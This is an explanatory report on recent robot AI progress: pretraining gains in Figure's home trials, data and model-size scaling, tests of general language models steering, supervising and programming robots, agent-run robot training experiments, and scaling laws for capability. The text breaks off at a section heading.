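The two columns compare policies that differ only in their starting point. Figure trained both on the same recordings of each job, with the same network design and settings. One started from random values, while the other had first gone through pretraining, a long round of learning from general data. That data came from Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks.

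Trials earned no partial credit, and any trial in which a person had to step in for safety counted as a failure. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began. An AI model then checked that none of these items appeared in the recordings of the three jobs, and people reviewed its findings. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels afresh instead of returning them to fixed positions. Each job used the same version of the software in every home. Infobae describes the evaluations as blind. With 420 trials on each side, chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

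The videos behind this gain come from people rather than robots. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it pays people to film themselves at home and at work, and that its app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, which is about 43,000 hours a day. Every 1,000 hours cover 373 tasks and 116 environments, so the training videos almost certainly included beds and towels. According to Infobae, none of the tested jobs makes up more than 1.9% of the dataset, which Figure offers as evidence that no single job dominates it. Even so, 1.9% of one day's uploads, before any filtering, would be roughly 800 hours.

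### How much of the gain is new ability

Pretraining raised the rate of completed jobs nearly sevenfold, but the amount of useful work probably rose by less. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys and has the same chance of succeeding with each one. Clearing the whole room in 40% of trials requires a success rate of about 94% per toy, while clearing it in 5% of trials, the rate without pretraining, requires about 81%. An eightfold rise in tidy rooms could therefore come from a much smaller rise in the number of toys put away. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures probably cluster in difficult rooms.

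RoboLab shows the same pattern. On complex tasks, π0.5 earned 44% of the available partial credit but completed only 13.5% of the trials, so it often did part of the job and then failed. For a robot like this, a moderate improvement at each step can produce a large jump in finished jobs. A customer who wants the floor clear would notice that jump even if the robot had improved gradually.

Helix 2.5 extended the robot's range to more homes and objects, but not to more jobs. Each of the three jobs still needed its own policy and its own training data, which Figure collected elsewhere. Nobody has shown Helix 2.5 walking into a home and doing a fourth job that it had no recordings of. In the output formula, this kind of progress raises the task share by letting a robot do known work in more places, but it falls short of the general "any request" ability that 1X advertises for its NEO.

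For someone who already has a Figure robot, the more relevant comparison may be with Helix 02, the software Figure had already developed, than with the policy without pretraining, which Figure built for the experiment. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 only matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy on the same task. But Figure tested Helix 02 in the place where it had trained, whereas Helix 2.5 worked in homes it had never seen and used half as much data on the task. Updating from Helix 02 to Helix 2.5 would let the robot work in many more homes at about the same success rate, and would reduce the data needed to teach it each new job.

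The robot is still slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the demonstration videos, notes that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, or at least 75 seconds each. Tidying was quicker. In one video it took about a minute and a half, though a person handed the robot the basket. In the same video the robot missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. Figure considers this ability to correct itself one of the most important effects of pretraining.

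### Which data makes the difference

In a similar but more detailed experiment, Physical Intelligence trained several versions of π0.5 for the same wheeled robots, leaving out a different part of the training data each time. The results below are for familiar conditions, except the last column, which shows how often the robot followed the instruction in unfamiliar conditions.

| Training data | Success | Followed the instruction | Followed it in unfamiliar conditions |
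|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 86% | 80% |
| Without data from the original π0 collection, recorded on other robot bodies | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 66% | 33% |

The web data made almost no difference to success in familiar conditions but helped when conditions changed. The recordings from other homes mattered most, even though they came from robots that couldn't move around. Without them, the robot followed unfamiliar instructions about a third as often. This is encouraging for updates, because a company could improve a robot in one home with data from different robots in other homes.

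Xiaomi collected most of its training data without robots. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that people recorded over 100,000 hours of movements with a handheld gripper fitted with cameras. As Xiaomi trained on more of this data, the model's success rate on physical robots in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75%. Making the model bigger also helped, but much less. The model still needed further training on recordings from actual robots, partly because a robot arm moves differently from a hand holding a gripper.

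These results weaken the idea that robot data has to accumulate slowly because robots are slow and scarce. People with phones or cheap grippers can record far more data than a company's robots can. A developer might spend a year collecting video and steadily improving its policy, then deliver all of that improvement to robot owners in a single update.

A robot can sometimes improve even when its model stays the same. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports a test in which a general language model had to stand three bottles upright using physical arms. New control software alone raised its successes from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Succeeding twice as often and working about four times as fast would raise output about eightfold on that one task, although four minutes is still very slow for three bottles.

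### What these trials can't show

Most of the real-robot numbers above come from the company that built the software. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Helix 2.5's results have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure's comparison looks well designed, and a company that wanted only to impress would be unlikely to publish a 40% success rate. But Figure still chose the jobs, the time limits and the region. If it had tried ten jobs and reported only the best three, readers couldn't tell from the published trials. Estimating what share of housework the robot can do would require someone outside Figure to pick the jobs.

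The choice of tasks can also decide which policy looks best. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from Understanding Robots, examines RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks on which a general language model briefly had the highest average score. The model did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The specialised robot policies showed the opposite pattern. A couple more precision tasks might have put a different model on top, and an owner whose robots insert tubes into racks would learn little from the average.

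Small numbers of trials also make results uncertain. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, whose true success rate could be anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. In the bottle test, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 69%. NVIDIA adds that most published benchmarks run too few trials to tell two policies apart reliably. Toyota Research Institute, by contrast, ran 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials to compare pretrained policies with policies trained for a single task.

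The trials are also short. Each one begins after a person has set up the scene and ends when the robot finishes or fails, so mistakes don't carry over into the next job as they would in a home. If success at each of Figure's three jobs were independent, a robot asked to tidy the living room, fold the towels and make the bed would complete all three about one time in six, compared with about one in 2,000 without pretraining. Despite that improvement, the owner would still have something to fix on most days. Market Business News notes that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

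Thirty homes also can't include everything a robot will encounter in thousands of homes. Understanding Robots describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface its engineers tried, but tripped on an extremely high-friction, textured carpet, after which the engineers bought many carpets.

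## Tests of general AI models in control of robots

Most of the policies compared so far learned from recordings of robots or of people handling objects. AMP1, the language-model agent that leads NVIDIA's simulated benchmark with 86%, probably relies on a general AI model instead. If general improvements in AI models also make them better at controlling robots, a jump in AI capability could cause a jump in robotics without more robot data.

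A general model can improve a robot in three ways:

- It can steer the robot directly, choosing each movement from camera images and sensor readings.
- It can supervise a policy that somebody has already trained, by giving it instructions or correcting its movements.
- It can do a robotics engineer's work, which means writing control programs or training new policies.

A model that steers or supervises a robot has to keep running while the robot works, and the robot has to wait for it. If the model does the engineering instead, it finishes before the robot starts work, and the robot runs the resulting software at full speed.

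### Six simulated machines

*Claude plays robotics*, which Berman and colleagues published at Anthropic in July 2026, reports tests of 12 AI models on six simulated machines. Three are toy systems: a pendulum to balance, a hopper to keep moving, and a set of pinball flippers to keep a ball in the air. The researchers invented the pinball task so that no model could have learned it from published examples. The other three are a Unitree Go2 robot dog with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm with seven.

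The models could control each robot in up to four ways. In direct control, the model set the motor forces at every step or, for the arm, the gripper's next movement. It could also write a Python program to control the robot, train a new policy by reinforcement learning, or send commands to an existing policy.

The composite score, a normalised average over machines and tasks, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the highest of any model. Newer models beat older ones most consistently when the models could give high-level commands. On the toy problems, most of the newer models' advantage came after the first attempt. Old and new models usually started about equally badly, but the newer ones learned more from seeing what went wrong. This is less useful on a physical robot, which can break when it falls, than in a simulator that resets itself.

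Some results were very poor, well below the average. Several models wrote programs that balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But when the dog could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. No model got the humanoid up from the floor in any trial.

The arm had to do 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models controlled the arm directly, Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 of 200 trials (5.5%), and several models scored zero. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often than their predecessors, so they failed later in the task.

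The researchers gave the models a simple tool, a small red cross to move around the gripper camera's picture to find out which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, so much of its trouble was in working out where things were relative to the gripper. A general model's score therefore depends partly on the tools it is given.

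The researchers also connected models to a real Go2, using its existing walking software. One task was to find and walk up to an overturned table about 8 metres behind the robot. The models generally turned until the table came into view and approached it, but many stopped too early, and older ones walked past it. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for the table's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot. Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the way, then steered the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. The runs were informal, so there are no success rates, but the failures in seeing and in remembering where the robot was matched those in simulation.

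### Why the simulator had to wait

A legged robot needs constant correction to stay upright. At about 83 commands a second, a command is due every 12 milliseconds, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds even without extended reasoning. A humanoid that lost its balance would hit the floor before the next command arrived.

Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands, so the results for the legged robots and the toys show what these models could do if they were 200 to 400 times faster, or after eight or nine doublings of speed. The model would also have to be near the robot, because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of optical fibre and back, which would use up nearly all the time between commands.

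Specialised policies avoid this problem by being small and planning a little ahead. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a full second of movements. Outside estimates put the largest general models at trillions of parameters, hundreds of times as many as π0. For walking, a layered system like Figure's, in which a small controller keeps the robot balanced, is probably still the sensible arrangement.

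An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while it waits. The researchers got the 5.5% result without pausing the arm's simulation. The delays still make an arm slow, though, and it can't respond quickly if something slips.

### Supervising a trained policy

Berman and colleagues also paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA, on the same kitchen tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could pass it on, edit it or replace it. Every model did much better this way than when it steered the robot alone, but substantially worse than MolmoAct on its own, which succeeds 86% of the time according to Understanding Robots.

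MolmoAct was usually right on these tasks, while the language models were bad at choosing movements themselves, so most of their changes to its plan made it worse. To improve on 86%, a supervisor has to step in only when MolmoAct is about to fail, and then choose a better movement. Mythos Preview was the best at direct control, but it was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode good proposals more often.

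The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, so a supervising model could not lower the success rate by intervening. Several models did better than MolmoAct did alone, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the trials. Each model had only 36 trials. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 still followed MolmoAct about as closely as they had when it was right.

This suggests that a company with robots in use should add a general model for unfamiliar jobs, but not for work the policy already does well. It is difficult to tell the two kinds of work apart, although the newer Claude models showed some ability to recognise when MolmoAct was failing.

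### GPT-6 Astra on real arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after Anthropic's study, and it was much better at controlling robot arms. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, told Understanding Robots that the success rate on one easy task, placing a block in a bowl, rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, tested Astra on harder tasks with real robot arms that had two-fingered grippers. Astra had no training for the tasks and worked from instructions, pictures or a video of a person. It requested camera images, wrote short programs to calculate positions, sent the gripper to a target and then checked the result. The table gives average times and model costs for successful trials. The faster version groups several movements into one request and reuses measurements.

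| Task | Success | Minutes | Cost | Success, faster version | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37.2 | $16.62 | 5 of 5 | 7.6 | $3.82 |
| Build a block pyramid | 10 of 10 | 21.6 | $11.69 | 5 of 5 | 10.0 | $4.19 |
| Build two block towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 | $9.92 | 5 of 5 | 6.6 | $2.82 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28.2 | $14.93 | – | – | – |
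| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 | $21.07 | 5 of 5 | 17.1 | $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 | $8.24 | 4 of 5 | 3.6 | $1.69 |
| Fold a towel, arms moving in turn | 5 of 5 | 50.8 | $24.14 | – | – | – |
| Fold a towel, arms moving together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 | $7.46 | – | – | – |

Altogether, the original version succeeded in 64 of 70 trials. This result isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 5.5%, because Astra could write its own programs and measure distances with a depth camera, and the red cross had already shown how much such tools help. Astra also worked at a fairly high level. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) explains that Astra chooses a position for the gripper, and a local controller calculates how to move it there. Robocurve's result is better evidence that the model itself improved, if Robocurve used the same set-up for both models.

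The arms were extremely slow. Astra took almost 51 minutes to fold a towel, while Figure's humanoid takes a little over a minute with a policy trained for the job. The faster version cut times by a factor of two to five using the same model, so much of the original time was unnecessary, but it still needed ten minutes to build a block pyramid. On a similar block-and-bowl task with a sheet of paper in the way, Understanding Robots reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 took seven minutes when it steered the robot, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model from the company Generalist.

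Cost is also a problem. The costs and times in the table work out to roughly $21 to $45 per hour of robot time, close to the $30 an hour that Binder uses for a human worker. If a person could assemble the eight parts in two minutes, their labour would cost about a dollar, compared with $3.82 for the faster version of Astra, not counting the robot itself. Cheaper and faster models could change this quickly. For now, steering makes most sense for jobs too rare to justify training a policy.

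There is little evidence from less tidy places. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) describes how Stanford's Movement Lab connected Astra to a Unitree robot in a kitchen it had never seen. Without extra training, the robot cleaned up and fetched an object it had seen earlier. But the article gives no success rate or time.

### Project Fetch

A general model can also help with the engineering, starting with the connection between the robot and a computer. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this in August 2025 with eight employees who were not roboticists. The company randomly split them into two teams of four and asked each team to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

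The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the four programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, because there were several ways to do it and some of the advice online was wrong. The other team abandoned the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. With one day and one team on each side, the exact ratio between the times means little, since a single bad decision could have delayed a team by an hour.

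Anthropic had also checked whether Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck connecting to the robot. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tried again with Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, entered a prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 finished the four shared tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. Opus 4.7 took just over 12 minutes to do those four tasks and detect the ball, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude.

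The comparison is with beginners, and experienced roboticists would have been much faster than either team. Still, Anthropic's models went from failing at the first step to finishing in minutes, and Ilie and colleagues say the company had made no concerted effort to make them better at robotics. This is some of the clearest evidence that general progress carries over to robotics engineering.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't make the robot dog fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The robot was physically capable of the task, since people had nudged the ball home using a hand controller and a researcher with more robotics experience had written a program that fetched it automatically. Opus 4.7 couldn't write software that tracked the rolling ball and corrected for its movement. None of the tasks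 required the model to develop the low-level control that keeps the dog on its feet.

### Agents that write control programs

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with engineering on the same two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting a banana in a bowl, standing a cup upright, stacking blocks and arranging letters to spell "SEAR". In the engineering test, a model practised each task for up to 12 hours and improved its own control program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on ten new arrangements of the objects. In the steering test, the model stayed in control of the robot for five new arrangements.

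Astra scored 41% with its frozen programs and 88% when it steered the robot live, counting partial credit. Steering took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 for a frozen program. The frozen programs probably got more done per minute, but they failed more than half the time, and someone has to clear up after each failure. Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, scored about the same either way, with 70% for frozen programs and 66% for live steering. Even when the researchers asked it to steer, it wrote scripts that issued 99% of the robot's commands.

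Many of the frozen programs failed because of rules that the models had adopted during practice. Fable 5.1, for example, set the arm's maximum reach at 0.49 metres, although the arm could have reached 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted 15 degrees. Wang and colleagues traced 87 of 116 failed or partly successful trials to such self-imposed limits, and found no arrangement that was physically impossible for the robot. Another round of programming could fix such failures without changes to the hardware.

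The same group tested five models on 330 simulated tasks, including 105 from RoboLab. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index mostly did better at controlling robots, and small differences on the index corresponded to large differences in robot performance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were one index point apart but scored about 62% and 47% on RoboLab. π0.5 scored 28.0% on NVIDIA's full set of 120 RoboLab tasks without practising them, whereas the five models had up to two hours to work on each task. Five models are too few to establish a reliable relationship, but the pattern is what one would expect if general AI progress also improves robot control.

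Programs written by one model could also help another. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on RoboLab rose from 47% to 61% when it could use a library of routines that Opus 5 had written. A robot maker might be able to pay for the best model once and then distribute its programs to cheaper systems.

Programs written by a model can also control a robot quickly. Fable 5.1 spent two and a half hours learning to type on a number pad with a 22-joint robotic hand. The hand then typed the first 100 digits of π three times at 5.1 keys a second, with one wrong digit in 300. It didn't have to wait for a language model between keystrokes, though this was one narrow task in a fixed place.

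These programs also depend on the camera's position. When Wang and colleagues moved the main camera in simulation, the success rate of programs written by Opus 5 fell to 9%, because the programs still calculated positions from the old camera angle. VLAs that Opus 5 had trained kept 69%. An update made of written programs could therefore fail on robots with misaligned cameras, where a trained policy would mostly keep working.

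### Agents that train policies

In SEAR's training experiments, Opus 5 used its own programs to generate demonstrations and then trained π0.5 on them. The trained model almost matched the programs on the simpler household tasks (94.0% against 94.4%), but it scored only 47% on RoboLab, where the programs scored 68%. An AI agent can do the training, but it still needs enough data. The model did very well on tasks with at least 300 successful demonstrations and badly on those with fewer than 50.

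Berman and colleagues found that nearly all the models did worse on the toy problems when they trained a policy from scratch by trial and error than when they wrote a program. To train a policy, a model had to define the reward, set up the training and wait for results, and a mistake at any step could ruin the run. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent developing a simulated robot dog's walk, and likewise reports that the job involved much engineering and troubleshooting as well as tuning.

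The strongest test on physical machines is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley let coding agents run experiments on two-armed robots. The agents read research papers, changed the training code, tried the new policy on the robot and used the results to plan the next experiment. They developed policies that inserted pins into 4-millimetre holes and cut zip ties, with a reported success rate of 99%.

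That figure allows up to eight retries per trial. If the tries were independent, a policy that had a 44% chance of success on each of eight attempts would also reach 99%. The actual policies may be much better than that, because the agents had to achieve 50 successes in a row on pin insertion, but a factory would still care how many tries each pin took.

People also had to help before the agents could work alone. They gave examples of success and failure, and their feedback guided the agents in setting safety limits, building a way to reset the task, and checking the result automatically. This setup is needed only once for each task, but it may take a lot of work for jobs such as cooking, where resetting means cleaning the kitchen and buying more food.

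All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two failed with a real robot, where friction and the robot's behaviour varied between trials. Adding robots reduced the time needed, but less than proportionally. Going from one robot to eight cut the block task from about five hours to two, and pin insertion from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, and the robots stood idle more often. Xiao and colleagues also found that total language-model computation rose much faster than the time fell.

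### Unitree Rehearsal

Unitree wants to make this kind of experiment its normal way of developing robots. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, presented the Rehearsal project at a company conference in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026. According to Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides entra en otra fase*, AI agents search for research papers, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The best versions then run on real robots. A separate system scores the results, with human help where necessary, and the scores guide the next round.

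Wang Xingxing says that a stronger general model makes the whole loop more effective. If so, any speed-up that AI brings to AI research would also speed up robotics. However, Xataka considers what Unitree has disclosed closer to a proof of concept. Unitree has not shown how much faster Rehearsal develops a skill than its engineers do, or how well the skills work in new places. ENPIRE's measurements are therefore better evidence for the approach than anything Unitree has released.

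Unitree has tried GPT-6 on its robots. The robots painted pictures and played a board game without training for either, and they changed the water and mixed colours while painting. Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение* notes that the audience saw only videos. Unitree's Wang Xingxing says the main remaining problem, which he calls the gap of the last millimetre, is matching the model's inputs and outputs to the robot's actual movements.

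Astra seems to have changed Wang Xingxing's expectations. In August 2026, Reuters' *Humanoid robots nearing ChatGPT moment as physical AI advances* reported that he expected a major leap in robot software to take two to three years at best and five to ten at the latest. After Astra's release, he told an audience in Shanghai that it could come within one or two years, perhaps directly from the next GPT model. He would count the leap as made when a robot can do 80% of its assigned tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from spoken or written commands. Wang sells robots and his company had just gone public, so he has reasons to be optimistic, but he also had those reasons in August.

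In November, he acknowledged that automated self-improvement was progressing more slowly in robotics than in large AI models. According to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), he also said that Unitree could easily manage 10,000 robots for testing. That would provide enough robots, but someone would still have to build tasks that reset and score themselves. In ENPIRE, using eight times as many robots made the work only about two and a half times as fast, so a fleet of 10,000 would need a much better way to divide up the experiments.

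## How suddenly capability has risen

When Wang Xingxing suggested that the next GPT model might bring the leap in robotics, he was assuming that capability can jump, or rise far above its earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for jumps, measures their size by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. Whether AI has recently made a jump depends largely on how capability is measured.

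### One model on two measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows a less dramatic rise. Astra scored 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 a year Epoch has measured since 2024.

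Both measures can be right. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Scores stay near zero until models reach that range, rise quickly with moderate improvement within it, and level off near the maximum once models pass it. A combined index rises more smoothly because, at any time, some of its benchmarks are too easy and others too hard for scores to change much. RoboLab is also a single benchmark, so the tripling of its best score in seven months is weak evidence that robotics as a whole sped up.

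The software around a model also affects how capable it is. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with different connecting software, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The 62.7% is the fairer comparison with other models, but an owner who installs an update gets both the model and the software around it.

Much larger jumps have happened in other technologies. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the old rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which sped up messages across the ocean, and the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts chose many of these trends because somebody already suspected a jump, so jumps are probably less common than the list suggests.

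One of the ten is the George Washington Bridge. When it opened in 1931, its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record. Its predecessor was also a suspension bridge, and the jump came from a decision to build a much bigger one. A developer could produce a similar jump in robotics by suddenly using far more computing power on a method that already works.

### How steady progress becomes finished jobs

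A moderate gain at each step can produce a large jump in the share of jobs a robot finishes, as with the robot putting away 14 toys. If a job has 20 steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability p²⁰. A robot that gets 95% of steps right finishes about 36% of its jobs. At 99% it finishes about 82%, and at 99.9% about 98%.

In the following invented example, developers halve the failure rate per step every year.

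| Year | Failure rate per step | 20-step jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 88% |

For the first year or so, the robot almost never finishes a job. Between years two and five, the share of jobs it finishes rises from one in eight to more than three in four. If the owner installs only one update in that period, the whole gain comes at once.

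By the same arithmetic, a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps has an even chance of finishing a job of about 14 steps. At 99%, the job can be about 70 steps long for the same odds, and at 99.9%, about 700.

Real failures aren't independent, though. They tend to cluster in difficult places. Suppose a robot gets every step right in half of the homes it visits and 90% of steps right in the other half, perhaps because the lighting is worse there. Its average is still 95% per step, but it finishes 56% of its jobs instead of 36%. Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, as when an awkward grip makes it harder to put an object down properly. This pushes the share of finished jobs below p²⁰.

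The ability to retry changes the result most. If a robot notices every failed step and tries once more with the same 95% chance, its success per step rises to 99.75% and it finishes 95% of its jobs. An update that only taught a robot to check its work could therefore greatly increase the share of jobs it finishes, provided that the robot can undo its mistakes. Retrying helps when it fails to pick up a toy, but not when it drops a glass and breaks it.

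Long jobs also require skills that tests of single steps don't measure. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports results from RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. Xiaomi's model scored 80.2% on single skills, and its closest rival, ABot-M0.6, scored 79.4%. On longer tasks that combined skills in ways absent from the training data, Xiaomi's model scored 32.1% and its rival 7.9%. Each task would have to chain together about 140 skills for the small difference in single skills to compound into that fourfold gap. More likely, Xiaomi's model was better at combining the skills it had learned.

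### Robot scaling laws

Developers of language models use scaling laws to predict how well a larger model will perform. These are formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, that relate a model's prediction error to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. If similar laws hold for robots, a developer might be able to predict a jump in capability. But lower prediction error is useful only if it makes the robot better at its work.

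Xiaomi had more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, but its computing budget limited its scaling tests to about 20,000. The company trained versions of the same model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of those 20,000 hours, then gave each version the same further training on robot data. It tested the robots on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. They had trained on these tasks, but not in the test locations or with the test objects.

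Prediction error fell as the data grew. The success rate on real robots rose from 26% without the recordings to 53% with an eighth of them, 69% with half and 75% with all, so more than half of the gain came from the first eighth. On the shoe task, success rose from zero to 75%.

Xiaomi gives no formula for this relation, but its figures imply that, from an eighth of the data upwards, each doubling of the data removed roughly a fifth of the remaining failures. If that continued, going from 75% to 99% success would take about 15 more doublings, or several hundred million hours of recordings. Three doublings are too few to predict fifteen with confidence, but the calculation suggests that reaching the reliability customers want through more data alone might be very slow.

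Model size affected the robots' success rate more than the prediction errors would suggest. Prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data, which fits The Decoder's headline that more data beats bigger models. But on the real robots, quadrupling model size raised success from 61% to 79%. That is about nine percentage points per doubling of size, compared with about seven per doubling of data. With only four tasks, the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that size matters much less than data.

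Pretraining also made new tasks easier to teach. Xiaomi's model learned four unfamiliar tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer with paper, from an average of nine hours of recordings per task. It succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5 trained on the same data.

### A formula for prediction error

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fitted an explicit formula to a different kind of robot software, a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. To plan, the program uses the world model to predict the results of many possible sequences of movements, then picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

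The researchers trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Training took between 2×10¹⁹ and 9.5×10²² FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The lowest prediction error L that they could reach with computing power C followed this relation:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that remains however much computing power the developer adds. A, α and γ are fitted constants. For scenes recorded with real arms, E = 0.218, A = 7.96×10⁻¹⁹, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. In an ordinary power law, γ is zero and each doubling of computing power removes the same percentage of the avoidable error, L − E. With this formula, the percentage grows as computing power increases.

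Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then tested it on models with 4 and 8 billion. The formula's predictions for the real-arm scenes were off by about 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. The models' prediction error was therefore quite predictable, and fell gradually from roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 0.23 at 10²².

What the models could do in a simulated kitchen changed more abruptly.

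| Task | Training at which the ability appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given position | About 10²⁰ |
| Do the same while holding an object | About 3×10²⁰ |
| Reach around an obstacle | About 10²¹ |
| Push an object towards a target | About 10²² |

No model succeeded at pushing until about 10²² FLOP, even though any movement of the object towards the target counted as success. Anyone who tested only this task would have seen no progress over most of the range and then a new ability.

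Lower prediction error did not always help either. At first, the models' scores on the obstacle task barely rose with computing power, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The researchers attributed this to training the models to predict only two steps ahead. When they changed the final phase of training to ten steps and added sharper images, the larger models outscored the smaller ones, showing abilities that the earlier scores had missed. The last two rows of the table come from models trained this way.

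On a real Franka arm, success generally rose with model size. The largest model succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 60%, 30% and 21% for the model half its size. π0.5 did better at pick-and-place, with 53%, but never completed a lift. The comparison is loose because π0.5 works from written instructions instead of a picture. The largest world model needed several seconds and a cluster of processors to plan, so it is not ready to install on a robot's own computer.

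### The data cost of precision

Precise work can make data requirements rise much faster. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to insert a square peg into a hole, varying the clearance P between 4 and 10 millimetres. The number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate followed this relation:

ln N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the success rate. The constant c, which was 2.35 millimetres for the peg, is the limit of precision. As the clearance approaches c, the amount of data needed grows without bound. Reducing the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres required about eight times as many demonstrations for a 50% success rate. The exact steepness of this increase is uncertain, because the researchers extrapolated some values of N from a second formula, and with the published constants, the two formulas give results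 that differ several-fold at 4 millimetres.

The limit depended on both hardware and software. Without its wrist camera, the arm's limit worsened from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. With clearer demonstrations, in which the peg went straight in without corrections at the entrance, the limit improved to 1.27 millimetres. A software update could bring the gains from better demonstrations to existing arms, but adding a missing camera would require new hardware.

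In another of the tasks, rolling a ball into a distant target, success did not improve predictably with data until the researchers made the network bigger. A developer using only the smaller network might have concluded that more data would not help.

Xu and colleagues judged the policies by whether they succeeded, because they found that prediction error was not a reliable guide to success. They tested only in simulation, so their results give no evidence about real robots. They also studied only policies that imitate demonstrations. Policies trained by trial and error might need a different amount of data.

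### Unused computing power

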